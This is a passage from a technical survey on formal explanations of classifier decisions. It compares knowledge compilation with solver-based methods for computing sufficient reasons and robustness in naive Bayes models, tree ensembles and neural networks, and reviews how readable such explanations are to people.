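The accuracies of Net 1 and Net 2 differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but the model robustness of Net 1 is more than three times that of Net 2. Networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in robustness. Net 1 is also the more accurate network, but two networks are too few to show how accuracy and robustness are related in general.

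Model robustness is an average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, and nearly all of these look like random noise. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how many pixel flips either network would withstand on images of real digits.

### Low robustness in random forests

Ji and Darwiche compiled random forests for 19 public data sets into tractable form and measured robustness on up to 100 test instances from each. Average robustness ranged from 1.00 to 1.90, so on every data set, changing fewer than two features was enough, on average, to overturn a decision. The table shows eight of the data sets. Its last two columns concern the shortest general necessary reasons for each decision.

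| Data set | Features | Average robustness | Average number of shortest reasons | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 1.90 | 2.55 | 0.0001 s |
| appendicitis | 7 | 1.88 | 19.75 | 1.93 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 1.73 | 7.69 | 0.16 s |
| twonorm | 20 | 1.66 | 9.30 | 0.16 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 1.41 | 7.59 | 3.73 s |
| magic | 10 | 1.19 | 10.12 | 0.52 s |
| ecoli | 7 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.03 s |
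| iris | 4 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 0.001 s |

Forests with more features were not reliably more robust. The ionosphere forest, with 34 features, had lower average robustness than the appendicitis forest, with seven, although the appendicitis average comes from only 16 test instances. High accuracy did not guarantee robustness either. The wine forest classified every test instance correctly, but its decisions withstood only slightly more changes than average.

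The lists of shortest changes are usually short enough to be useful. On 17 of the 19 data sets, fewer than ten general necessary reasons cover every shortest change to the average decision. Computing these reasons takes seconds at most, while compiling the wine forest took almost an hour per class. An organisation that has to examine many decisions needs to compile the classifier only once.

The low averages partly reflect how large a change to one feature can be. Many of these data sets consist of numeric measurements, and changing one can mean moving it from one end of its range to the other. Iris flowers, for example, are classified from only four measurements, so it is unsurprising that such a large change to one can alter the classification. Still, the averages show that these forests rarely have enough redundancy to tolerate one completely wrong value, such as a faulty sensor reading.

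### Checking that a feature pushes in the right direction

Robustness concerns the number of changes, but people often have expectations about their direction. In Darwiche's example, a loan applicant who differs from an approved applicant only in having a higher income should also be approved. A classifier that always meets such an expectation is monotone in that feature. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* extends compilation from explaining single decisions to verifying a classifier's behaviour, with case studies in medical diagnosis and educational assessment. In educational assessment, for instance, people would expect that an additional correct answer never turns a pass into a fail.

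For a class formula f and a binary feature X, the test is whether any instance satisfies

(f | ¬X) ∧ ¬(f | X).

If no instance is in the class with X negative and outside it with X positive, then making X positive can never remove an instance from the class. Checking this on an OBDD requires conditioning and negation, which take linear time, and conjoining two diagrams, which takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. One test per feature is enough for the whole classifier, because any larger change in the expected direction is a series of single changes.

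The original admissions classifier passes for all four features. For work experience, conditioning on ¬W gives FEG and conditioning on W gives G ∨ FE, and everyone who satisfies the first formula satisfies the second. The classifier with the protected feature R, "comes from a rich hometown", has the class formula

E(F(G ∨ W) ∨ ¬FR) ∨ GWR.

This classifier is monotone in E, G, W and R but not in F. If an applicant passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown but has neither good grades nor work experience, the classifier admits them as a repeat applicant and rejects them as a first-time applicant. If an applicant passed the exam and has good grades but has no work experience and no rich hometown, it admits them as a first-time applicant and rejects them as a repeat applicant. A failed monotonicity test always produces such a pair of instances, which an admissions officer can inspect and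 judge.

In a naive Bayes classifier with binary features, each feature value multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so changing a feature from 0 to 1 always shifts the odds in the same direction. The only unexpected result would be a shift in the wrong direction, which one can see from the factors without compiling the classifier. The test is more useful for classifiers in which features interact, such as general Bayesian networks, forests and neural networks.

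Monotonicity also simplifies the search for the fewest changes that overturn a decision. If a classifier is monotone in every feature, only switching positive features to negative can overturn an admission, and only the reverse can overturn a rejection.

### Large changes, impossible changes and likely changes

The number of features on which two instances differ is their Hamming distance. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) defines it alongside the Minkowski distances, which take the size of each difference into account:

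d(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences, and with p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean distance. As p grows without limit, it approaches the Chebyshev distance, the largest single difference.

The choice of distance matters for the 42-year-old patient with a body mass index of 28, whom the decision tree classifies as "yes". The decision has robustness 1 because a single change can overturn it, either lowering the index by just over 3 points or lowering the age by more than 24 years. The Hamming distance treats these changes as equal.

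The OBDD recursion can account for the size of changes if each change has its own cost instead of a cost of one. Adding the absolute differences in feature values gives the Manhattan distance. Adding their squares and taking the root at the end gives the Euclidean distance, and taking the larger of the two costs at each step, instead of their sum, gives the Chebyshev distance. It is harder to decide how changes in different features compare, such as how many years of age should count as much as one point of body mass index.

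Giving an impossible change an infinite cost rules it out, just as holding Susan's age fixed raised the robustness from 1 to 2. This works only for single features, so if two features are linked, as maternity leave is to employment, the recursion may still use a combination that cannot occur. The reported robustness then understates how many changes a real person's decision would withstand, but the guarantee for all smaller changes still holds.

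Counting changes also ignores how likely they are. Sala, Kabir and colleagues, in *Don't Fear the Bit Flips*, study classifiers whose inputs are corrupted by noise, and measure the probability that the classification stays the same. Suppose each feature of an admissions record has an independent 10 per cent chance of being recorded wrongly. The applicant with every feature positive then has a probability of about 0.96 of staying admitted. The + − − + and − + + + applicants both have robustness 1, but their probabilities are about 0.81 and 0.75. The second probability is lower because all three features in FEG have to be recorded correctly, unless an error in work experience compensates.

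## Scale compared with methods that explain without compiling

Building the circuit is often the step that takes the most computation in explaining a decision, but some explanations don't need a circuit. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds a sufficient reason for a naive Bayes decision directly from the classifier's parameters. For n features, its running time grows only as n log n.

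### Sorting instead of compiling

The method uses the logarithm of the odds, so each observation adds to a total instead of multiplying it. For the university applicant with all four features positive, the odds of admission are about 339 to 1, or log-odds of 5.82. The threshold of 0.50 corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the applicant has a margin of 5.82. Freeing a feature means letting it take either value. In the worst case the feature turns negative, which lowers the log-odds by 5.38 for work experience (W), 2.23 for a first application (F), 1.33 for the entrance exam (E) and 5.57 for good grades (G).

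Freeing a feature reduces the margin, and the reductions add up. E and F have the smallest reductions, which total 3.56 and are within the margin. Freeing W as well would bring the total to 8.94, which exceeds the margin, so W must stay fixed, and so must G, whose reduction is even larger. The result is WG. No other choice frees more features, so WG is also a shortest sufficient reason. Sorting the reductions is the slowest step.

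To overturn the decision with the fewest changes, one first removes G, the feature whose loss lowers the score most. This leaves the applicant 0.26 above the threshold. Losing W too leads to a rejection, so the decision has robustness 2.

Marques-Silva and colleagues can also list further reasons, with only log-linear time between one and the next. A simple search shows why this is possible. The four costs add up to 14.50, so the features in a reason must account for at least 14.50 − 5.82 = 8.68. The search goes from the most expensive feature to the cheapest and tries both keeping and freeing each one:

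- G and W together reach 10.94, so WG is a reason.
- G without W needs both F and E, which brings the total to 9.13 and gives FEG.
- Without G, the other three features reach 8.94, which gives WFE.

Each reason is minimal because the total is too low without the last feature added, which contributes the least. A single addition shows when a branch can no longer reach 8.68, so the search spends little time on branches that can't. The compiler-based method that Marques-Silva and colleagues used for comparison could handle only 9 of their 37 classifiers.

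This speed doesn't contradict the proof that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. Finding a sufficient reason only requires the worst case for one instance, whereas an OBDD also makes it easy to count the instances in the class. Take the classifiers that encode the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4 in that proof. With every feature positive, their log-odds are 6 and 7, and freeing a feature lowers the worst-case log-odds by twice its number. In both cases one can free the first two features, which lowers the worst case by 6 and leaves the third feature as the reason. The calculation is the same for both lists and doesn't show that only the first can be split into two parts with equal sums. Counting the positive instances on an OBDD would show this immediately.

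### Dropping features with a solver

The sorting method works for any linear classifier, but not for a boosted tree ensemble. Such an ensemble, often trained with XGBoost, adds up scores from many trees. One feature's effect on a score can depend on other features, so adding up each feature's worst case no longer gives the right answer.

Without compiling the classifier, one can still drop features one at a time and test whether the rest fix the decision, as on a compiled circuit, but with a solver doing each test. The solver searches for an input that agrees with the instance on the remaining features but gets a different class. If it finds one, the dropped feature goes back in, and if it proves there is none, the feature stays out. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the number of solver calls is proportional to the number of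 features.

SAT solvers handle only true-or-false variables, while SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also handle arithmetic and can add up scores directly. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes an SMT encoding. Each path in a tree has a formula requiring that, if all the tests on the path hold, the tree's output equals the score at the path's leaf.

This encoding keeps the scores that compilation discards, so it can also be used to check the model's confidence. For the applicant with every feature positive, WG guarantees admission, but the probability could be as low as 0.9057. Guaranteeing at least 0.95 requires adding F or E. A compiler would need to build another circuit with a threshold of 0.95 to answer the same question.

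Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, avoid arithmetic constraints because these slow the solver down. They instead use a MaxSAT solver, which finds the assignment that satisfies the greatest total weight of clauses. With it they compute the largest lead that each other class can have over the predicted one. If this lead is negative for every other class, the remaining features guarantee the prediction.

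*Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a small ensemble that sorts iris flowers into three species, with two trees per species. For a flower with petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide, the ensemble's scores are 0.72 for setosa, −0.40 for versicolor and −0.41 for virginica.

1. No tree tests the sepals, so the procedure drops sepal length and sepal width.
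2. If petal length is free, versicolor can lead setosa by 1.09, which happens when the petals are at least 3 cm but less than 4.9 cm long. Petal length has to stay.
3. If petal width is free and petal length is 1.4 cm, no score changes, and the best rival remains 1.12 behind. The procedure drops petal width.

The sufficient reason is "petal length is 1.4 cm".

### Shortest and most general reasons

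As on a circuit, dropping features one at a time may not lead to a shortest reason. To find a shortest reason, one can combine the solver with a program that computes smallest hitting sets. That program proposes a set of features to keep, and the solver looks for a counterexample. Each counterexample shows that a reason must contain at least one of the features that changed. For the applicant with every feature positive, the search could go as follows:

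| Features kept | Counterexample (W F E G) | What a reason must contain |
|---|---|---|
| none | − + + − | W or G |
| W | + − + − | F or G |
| G | − − + + | W or F |
| W and G | none | – |

No single feature meets all three requirements in the last column, so WG is a shortest reason. The solver needed only three counterexamples, although the classifier rejects ten of the sixteen possible applicants.

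*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loop to find explanations that give intervals instead of exact values. The iris flower would get the same scores for any petal length below 3 cm, so "below 3 cm" is more informative than "1.4 cm". An optimiser proposes the largest region around the instance that avoids every counterexample found so far, and a solver searches it for a new one. The region is final when the solver finds none.

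More general explanations take longer to compute. For forests trained on the appendicitis data, an ordinary interval explanation took 0.16 seconds on average and covered 5.3 per cent of the input space. The most general one took 97 seconds and covered 18.4 per cent. Running time also depends on the optimiser. On the wine data, the best MaxSAT version ran out of time on 20 of 25 instances, while an integer programming solver finished all 25, in 196 seconds on average.

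### Why a solver's formula gives no complete reason

Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that solvers can handle forests with more trees than their own compiler can. Solvers owe this advantage partly to extra variables. The small forest from earlier says yes if at least two of the conditions A (x < 3), B (y ≥ 3) and C (x < 5) hold. A solver encoding introduces one variable for the vote of each tree:

t₁ ⇔ A, t₂ ⇔ B, t₃ ⇔ C, and t₁ + t₂ + t₃ ≥ 2.

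An encoding of this kind stays short even for 100 trees because it uses extra variables to count the votes. The solver sets these variables itself while it looks for a counterexample. Without them, expressing "at least 50 of the 100 trees vote yes" as a conjunction of clauses over the votes alone would require a clause for every group of 51 trees, or about 10²⁹ clauses.

But the encoding is not a class formula. If x is 1 and y is 4, all three trees vote yes, yet the encoding is false when t₁ is false. The complete reason comes from an operation on a formula that contains only the features, so one would have to eliminate the vote variables and then convert the result to a tractable form, which is what a compiler does.

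A solver has to search again for each new decision, though it can reuse its encoding. The reasons it finds are as exact as those from a circuit, but the circuit represents all the reasons for a decision at once.

### How large a tree ensemble solvers can explain

Izza and colleagues also tested random forests in which each tree contributes class probabilities instead of a single vote. On about 30 data sets, with forests of 434 to 6,014 nodes, the average time to find one sufficient reason ranged from 0.07 to 28 seconds and was less than two seconds for most data sets.

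Some of these data sets also appear in Ji and Darwiche's experiments, which allows a rough comparison. The last column below gives the compilation time for all classes divided by the solver's time for one reason. This ratio is the number of decisions one would have to explain before compilation saved time, even if reading a reason off the circuit took no time.

| Data set | Nodes, compiled forest | Compilation time | Nodes, solver's forest | Solver time per reason | Decisions to break even |
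|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waveform-21 | 279 | 468 s | 1,550 | 5.51 s | 85 |
| iris | 1,084 | 12 s | 734 | 0.09 s | 130 |
| banknote | 1,996 | 29 s | 1,348 | 0.21 s | 140 |
| ann-thyroid | 2,092 | 1.9 hours | 1,094 | 1.53 s | 4,400 |
| appendicitis | 1,292 | 1.1 hours | 980 | 0.24 s | 17,000 |
| wine-recog | 403 | 2.6 hours | 592 | 0.29 s | 33,000 |

The forests and the machines differ, so the times are comparable only to within an order of magnitude. The waveform result makes compilation look better than it should, because the compiled forest is less than a fifth the size of the other. A bank that makes thousands of decisions a day with the same model could save enough time on explanations to make up for even the longer compilation times, but it would have to compile again whenever it retrained the model. A hospital that explains a few dozen diagnoses, using a forest as difficult as the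 wine one, would do better with a solver.

For boosted trees, Hu and colleagues report an average of 0.72 seconds per reason on 21 tabular data sets, and never more than 14 seconds. These ensembles had about 400 different paths on average. They then tested the method on the MNIST digits, where a single reason can take up to 784 × 9 = 7,056 solver calls, one for each combination of a pixel and a rival class. They limited these tree ensembles to 20,000 paths because the existing method could not handle more.

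They found that explanation is much faster if the scores in the model have fewer digits. With rounded scores, a SAT solver can replace the MaxSAT solver, because checking whether the rival's total is at least as high becomes a comparison of sums of whole numbers. In the iris example, weights of 0.59033, 0.20329 and 0.20348 become 6, 2 and 2 after rounding to one decimal place and multiplying by ten. Dividing by two reduces them to 3, 1 and 1, and smaller numbers give a smaller formula. The table also includes a rule ensemble, which adds up scores from separate if-then rules instead of trees.

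| Digit classifier | Paths or rules | Accuracy, full scores | Time per reason | Accuracy, one decimal | Time per reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trees per class | 10,444 | 95.7% | 3,025 s | 95.7% | 39 s |
| 100 trees per class | 14,199 | 97.0% | 4,940 s | 96.9% | 354 s |
| 1,500 rules per class | 14,823 | 95.6% | 4,262 s | 93.3% | 26 s |

Hu and colleagues recommend rule ensembles, which were the fastest to explain. But their results also support rounding the trees, which cut the time for the first model from 50 minutes to 39 seconds without lowering its accuracy. With two decimal places, the SAT method explained at most 68 of 100 images per tree ensemble within two hours, and only two or three for some ensembles. The guarantee applies only to the rounded model, so that model must also make the decisions.

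The largest of these ensembles has 1,000 trees in total, a realistic number. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives the ordinary example of an ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6 that predicts household income from a survey with 15,000 variables. Such an ensemble can have up to 32,000 paths, about twice as many as any tree ensemble in the digit experiments. Solvers can therefore explain tree models close to the size of those in use, but at the upper end an explanation can take more than an hour. Ji and Darwiche's compiler can handle 1,000 trees only when it produces circuits that don't support fast computation of reasons.

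### Neural networks

For a neural network, a verifier can do the testing. This program takes a range of values for each input and tries to prove that the network gives the same class throughout those ranges. Testing a feature means letting it and the features already dropped take any value while keeping the others fixed.

Most modern verifiers can handle ReLU neurons, which return their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden ReLU neurons, one for x₁ − x₂ and one for x₂ − x₁. The network returns yes if the two neurons' outputs add up to at most 1. It always returns yes, because the sum is the distance between the inputs, which is at most 1.

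A quick check that looks at each neuron separately cannot prove that the sum never exceeds 1. Either neuron can reach 1, so the check only shows that the sum is at most 2. The verifier has to consider two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron returns zero, and otherwise the first one does, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases. Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, which is the main obstacle to verifying large networks.

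If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, one can keep that feature in the explanation, which still guarantees the decision but may be longer than necessary. Compilation has no similar fallback, because an unfinished circuit cannot be used to explain any decision.

The solver experiments in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* included only small neural networks, for which an explanation took less than a second on average. Compilers have produced complete circuits for small networks that take images of up to 256 pixels as input. Neither method is close to producing exact explanations for the language models in everyday use, which have billions of weights.

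### Questions that favour a compiled circuit

The best method depends on the question as well as the model. The table's results on shortest reasons and fewest changes for trees and neural networks come from *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026).

| Question | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one sufficient reason | log-linear time | polynomial time | one hard test per feature |
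| Find a shortest sufficient reason | log-linear time | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Find the fewest changes | log-linear time | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Count the instances in a class | NP-hard | polynomial time | NP-hard |

Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are harder than any problem in NP, because even checking a proposed solution can be difficult. A neural network's decision has exponentially many candidates for a shortest reason, and testing each one requires a difficult search. A tractable circuit makes the test easy but does not reduce the number of candidates.

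Counting benefits most from compilation. Audemard and colleagues describe a forest of three trees that labels fruit as grape, banana or apple according to whether it is sweet, green and round. The forest gives a fruit every label that at least two trees assign to it. One of the eight possible fruits, which is neither sweet, green nor round, gets two labels, grape and banana. The fruit that is sweet, green and round gets no label.

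Audemard and colleagues prove that one can count such ambiguous or unlabelled inputs in polynomial time on any form of circuit that supports conditioning and counting. One can also list them with a polynomial delay between one and the next. A solver would instead find one such input, add a clause to exclude it and search again. For the class of 1,719,892 instances in the physics tutoring network described earlier, this would take more than 1.7 million solver calls.

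Compiling a solver encoding with its extra variables still gives the right count, because each instance determines how every tree votes and so corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment. The resulting circuit would, however, be unsuitable for computing the complete reason.

Compilation is also more worthwhile when all the reasons for a decision must be listed. In Ji and Darwiche's experiments, decisions on the waveform data had about 45 sufficient reasons on average, and listing them from the complete reason took 0.7 seconds. A solver that needed 5.5 seconds for each reason would take about four minutes to list them, so compilation would save time from the second decision onward. By the same calculation, the break-even point for the wine forest falls from 33,000 decisions to about 900. Listing can still be slow when there are many reasons, as on the ionosphere data, where the average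 decision had 761 and listing them took 77 seconds.

Some classifiers need no compilation because they are already tractable circuits. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers* that people increasingly use such circuits as classifiers. The polynomial-time methods described earlier apply to these classifiers directly.

### Combining circuits and solvers

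A circuit can also make a solver's work easier. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) defines a language in which users write their own explanation queries as logical formulas. A user can ask, for example, whether a feature belongs to every sufficient reason, or how many features can change without affecting the decision. The queries refer to the model only through two tests, one for whether a partial instance guarantees a yes and one for whether it guarantees a no.

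On a d-DNNF, both tests take polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues prove that any fixed query then needs only a fixed number of SAT calls, however large the circuit, although the calls can be slow. Computing a best explanation, such as a shortest sufficient reason, takes a polynomial number of calls. Some queries remain NP-complete even on decision trees, so they still need a solver after compilation. An earlier query language lacked these bounds on SAT calls, and some of its queries are far harder than NP-complete problems, even on decision trees.

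A compiled form can also make a question harder to answer. In *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro study conditions that guarantee a class for every instance satisfying them. These conditions may compare features with each other. In their example, a bank approves a loan whenever the applicant has stable employment and has either both debts and a good credit history or neither.

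Checking such a condition is easy for a single neuron. Debts and credit history must be equal, so the pair has only two possible values, and one adds the worse of these to the worst cases for the other features. In a binary decision diagram, the tests for the two features may be far apart, and whether a path is possible depends on both. With many such links, checking the diagram is coNP-complete. An auditor testing this kind of rule on a linear credit score should therefore work with the original weights.

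## Whether people can read the explanations

Computing an explanation quickly helps only if someone can understand it. That person might see the compiled circuit for the whole classifier, the complete reason for one decision, or a single sufficient reason.

The admissions classifier compiles into an OBDD with only five nodes, and its decisions have short explanations, such as the complete reason WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG and the sufficient reason WG. On real data, circuits and explanations differ far more in size. The tractable circuits for the wine forest have about 2.6 million nodes per class, while each sufficient reason contains at most 13 conditions because the data have only 13 features. The average decision has 40 sufficient reasons.

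Darwiche asks how to use complete reasons that are too complex for people to interpret. He doesn't answer directly, but the rest of his tutorial suggests extracting the sufficient and necessary reasons from the complete reason and showing people those. The complete reason is then an intermediate result for the computer. This works well if the extracted reasons are few and short.

### Reading a path through the diagram

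Anyone can follow an applicant's path through a small decision diagram from the root to the decision, but the path can include tests that don't matter. For the − + + + applicant, the admissions OBDD tests W, G, F and E in turn, so a reader might think that the lack of work experience contributed to the admission. But the only sufficient reason is FEG, which doesn't include W. The path of the rejected − + − + applicant also tests all four features, although the lack of work experience and the failed exam are enough for the rejection.

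*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) describes the same problem in finite automata, which read a word letter by letter and then accept or reject it. One automaton in the paper reaches an accepting state after the first two letters of "bbbbb" and stays there, so a reader who traces the path would give those two letters as the reason. But the third letter alone is enough, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in the third position.

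They also prove that, for certain families of languages, every deterministic automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states, yet no minimal explanation of a decision mentions more than a fixed number of letters. The explanations computed from a large circuit are therefore not necessarily long.

### The number and length of reasons

In the congressional voting study, each of the 30 sufficient reasons for classifying one member as a Republican contains at least nine of the 16 votes. Shih and colleagues list the votes in one of the two shortest reasons: yes votes on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, the right to sue under the Superfund law, and crime, and no votes on the budget resolution, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan contras, the MX missile, and duty-free exports.

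Someone who follows American politics can read this list without difficulty. It is still more than half of the voting record, and most of the classifier's reasons are longer:

| Votes in the reason | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | 35 | 308 | 143 | 19 | 1 |

The 506 reasons contain 10.3 votes on average. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) mentions a general criticism of this approach, that reasons may become too large to understand when there are many variables. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. All 506 reasons are longer than that. But the limit applies to what people can keep in mind at once, and a reader can go back over a written list.

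The number of reasons varies much more than their length. The table gives averages per decision for nine of the 19 random forests that Ji and Darwiche compiled into tractable form. The last column gives the number of shortest general necessary reasons, which together cover every way to overturn the decision with the fewest changes.

| Data set | Features | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons | Shortest general necessary reasons |
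|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| banknote | 4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| appendicitis | 7 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| segment | 19 | 28.9 | 38.9 | 6.9 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 40.3 | 45.0 | 7.6 |
| twonorm | 20 | 122.4 | 125.2 | 9.3 |
| ring | 20 | 132.0 | 236.9 | 3.2 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 761.0 | 777.9 | 7.7 |

On all 12 data sets with ten or fewer features, the average decision has fewer than seven sufficient reasons, so a person could read the whole list. Of the seven data sets with more features, only ann-thyroid also averages fewer than seven. The other six average between 29 and 761 reasons per decision. Many practical classifiers have more than ten features, so their lists are likely to be long.

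The last column is more encouraging. An ionosphere decision has 761 sufficient reasons on average but fewer than eight shortest general necessary reasons. It therefore takes much less reading to learn how to overturn the decision than to learn everything that supports it.

### Reasons made of pixels

Images have hundreds of features, and a single pixel means little to a reader. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) compared abductive explanations, another name for sufficient reasons, with their own method on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They observed that abductive explanations typically cover large connected regions of the digit. Such an explanation must guarantee the network's output for every possible pattern in the rest of the image, including patterns that would not occur in handwriting, so it often has to fix many pixels.

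Their own method trains a small network to find a mask that hides as much of the image as possible without changing the classification. Only about 8 to 16 of the 784 pixels (1 to 2 per cent) stay visible. During training, the method replaces the hidden pixels with random noise and penalizes masks for which the classification changes. This favours masks that preserve the classification under typical noise, but it doesn't prove that the classification stays the same for every possible set of values in the hidden pixels.

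The comparison is limited evidence about explanation length because it relies on looking at example images, and Suhail and colleagues give no pixel counts for the abductive explanations. The same image may also have a much shorter sufficient reason.

Some sufficient reasons for images are tiny. Darwiche shows one that consists of three white pixels, for a network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 in 16 × 16-pixel images. The network classifies every image with those three white pixels as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. This reason is easy to read, but it explains little about what makes a digit a zero. It is useful to an engineer because it shows that the network also classifies a vast number of images that look nothing like a 0 as 0s.

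### Picking one reason from many

A program that returns only one sufficient reason can easily mislead, even though the explanation is true. An applicant with every feature positive who sees only WG may conclude that the admission depends on good grades, but the classifier would admit the same person with poor grades, because of WFE. WG means that the other features are irrelevant as long as work experience and good grades stay as they are, but it does not mean that either of these is necessary.

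Two applicants with identical records could also receive different explanations if the program drops features in a different order for each. One would read that work experience and good grades were enough, and the other would read that a first application, a passed exam and good grades were enough. Both explanations would be correct, but the applicants might reasonably suspect that the university had treated them differently.

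An organization can hide a classifier's bias by choosing which reasons to publish. One of the reasons for admitting Robin, the applicant from a rich hometown, is EGR, which proves that the classifier is biased. A university that always published EFG instead would never reveal this. It could not hide a biased decision such as Scott's this way, because every reason for that decision includes the hometown.

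Showing a shortest reason gives people the least to read, but a shortest reason can be hard to compute, and there may be several, as in the voting example. Showing one also doesn't correct the mistaken belief that the features in the reason are indispensable.

A program can instead choose a reason that suits the reader. When it drops features one at a time, it can start with those the reader cares about least or cannot influence. It can also test whether a particular feature is essential by trying to drop it first, which succeeds exactly when some sufficient reason omits that feature. If the fully positive applicant asks whether work experience was essential, the program drops W first and ends with FEG, which shows that it was not. The reason WG would not have answered the question, because it includes W.

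With a reason circuit, people can ask whether the decision would have been the same without a certain feature, or whether certain features were enough, instead of reading a list of reasons. Each question takes a single evaluation to answer. For an ionosphere decision, a few yes-or-no answers are easier to absorb than 761 reasons. But people have to know what to ask. An applicant who has never heard that hometowns affect admissions is unlikely to ask about them, so an auditor should routinely ask that question.

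### Scoring features by how often they appear

Cuartas Granada and colleagues discuss a remedy that uses all the reasons at once, called formal feature attribution. The score of a feature is the share of sufficient reasons that contain it:

FFA(i) = (number of sufficient reasons that contain feature i) / (number of sufficient reasons).

For the applicant with every feature positive, the reasons are WG, WFE and FEG. Each feature appears in two of the three reasons, so each scores 2/3. These scores are easy to read, but they don't show which features suffice together. Work experience and good grades are enough for the decision, but a first application and a passed exam are not.

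The same calculation gives different scores when applied to the five necessary reasons, W ∨ F, W ∨ E, W ∨ G, F ∨ G and E ∨ G. W and G each appear in three of them and score 3/5, while F and E each appear in two and score 2/5. The score could also account for length by having each sufficient reason divide one point equally among its features. Averaged over the three sufficient reasons, W and G would then score 0.28 each and F and E 0.22. Whether all four features look equally important therefore depends on how the score is defined.

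Cuartas Granada and colleagues illustrate the method with a larger problem. They explain why a path of 13 moves through a maze fails to reach the exit without hitting a wall, in terms of the individual moves and with the length of the path fixed. There are eight sufficient reasons. One is the last move by itself, because every path of this length that ends with a move to the right fails. The other seven are pairs of earlier moves.

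| Move | Reasons that contain it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 9 and 10 | 2 each | 0.25 |
| 7, 12 and 13 | 1 each | 0.125 |

They conclude that move 11 matters most. But move 13 guarantees the failure by itself, even though it has the lowest score in the table. Any correction has to break every sufficient reason, so it must change move 13, which is the only move that every correction must change. Someone who used the scores to repair the path would start with the wrong move.

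Cuartas Granada and colleagues call the measure unbiased, and it is in the sense that it doesn't favour one reason over another. It summarises reasonably well how often a feature takes part in a reason, but it is a poor guide to what a person should change. Computing it requires the full list of reasons, and some of their maze problems did not finish within ten minutes. They measured only speed and say they did not test how meaningful the explanations are to people.

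### Experiments with people

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) ran the experiment closest to this question, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*. They used simple computer agents that drive on a highway, sort emergency patients by urgency, or play a hand game called chopsticks. For each action, they wrote a logical formula summarizing when the agent takes it, then compiled the formula into several of the forms described at the beginning, including d-DNNF and OBDD. They translated the results into English and presented them as indented lists.

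Twenty-five people recruited at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology answered 60 questions each. Each question showed a situation and a formula, and the participant had to decide whether an agent would take a given action. Some agents behaved absurdly, such as a car that merges left when there is a vehicle to its left, so participants had to read the formula instead of guessing from common sense.

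Participants answered 92.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about half expected from guessing, and took 32.5 seconds per question on average. The table shows which factors made a difference. Each entry is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if the factor made no difference, so small numbers indicate a real effect.

| Factor | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
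|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (driving, emergencies or game) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Size of the formula | 0.946 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Negated groups, such as "none of" | 0.046 | 0.806 | 0.532 |
| Branching on single features, as in an OBDD | 0.347 | 0.025 | 0.404 |
| And-decomposability | 0.996 | 0.176 | 0.040 |
| Determinism | 0.502 | 0.698 | 0.513 |
| A list of "ands" joined by "or" | 0.594 | 0.739 | 0.472 |
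| A list of "ors" joined by "and" | 0.836 | 0.695 | 0.424 |

The subject and the size of the formula clearly matter. Larger formulas affected people's speed and confidence but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. The evidence for the logical properties is weak, since three of the 18 tests in the last six rows fell below 0.05 and about one should by chance. The effect of negated groups is the most believable of the three because 23 of the 25 participants singled out "none of" as particularly hard in interviews. Sufficient reasons avoid this difficulty because they negate only single features.

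Booth and colleagues expected people to do best with a list of "ands" joined by "or", which many researchers consider the most readable form, but they found no such advantage. The complete reason takes this form when written as a list of sufficient reasons, and becomes a list of "ors" joined by "and" when written as a list of necessary reasons. The experiment provides no evidence that either list is more readable, although 25 participants may be too few to reveal a small difference.

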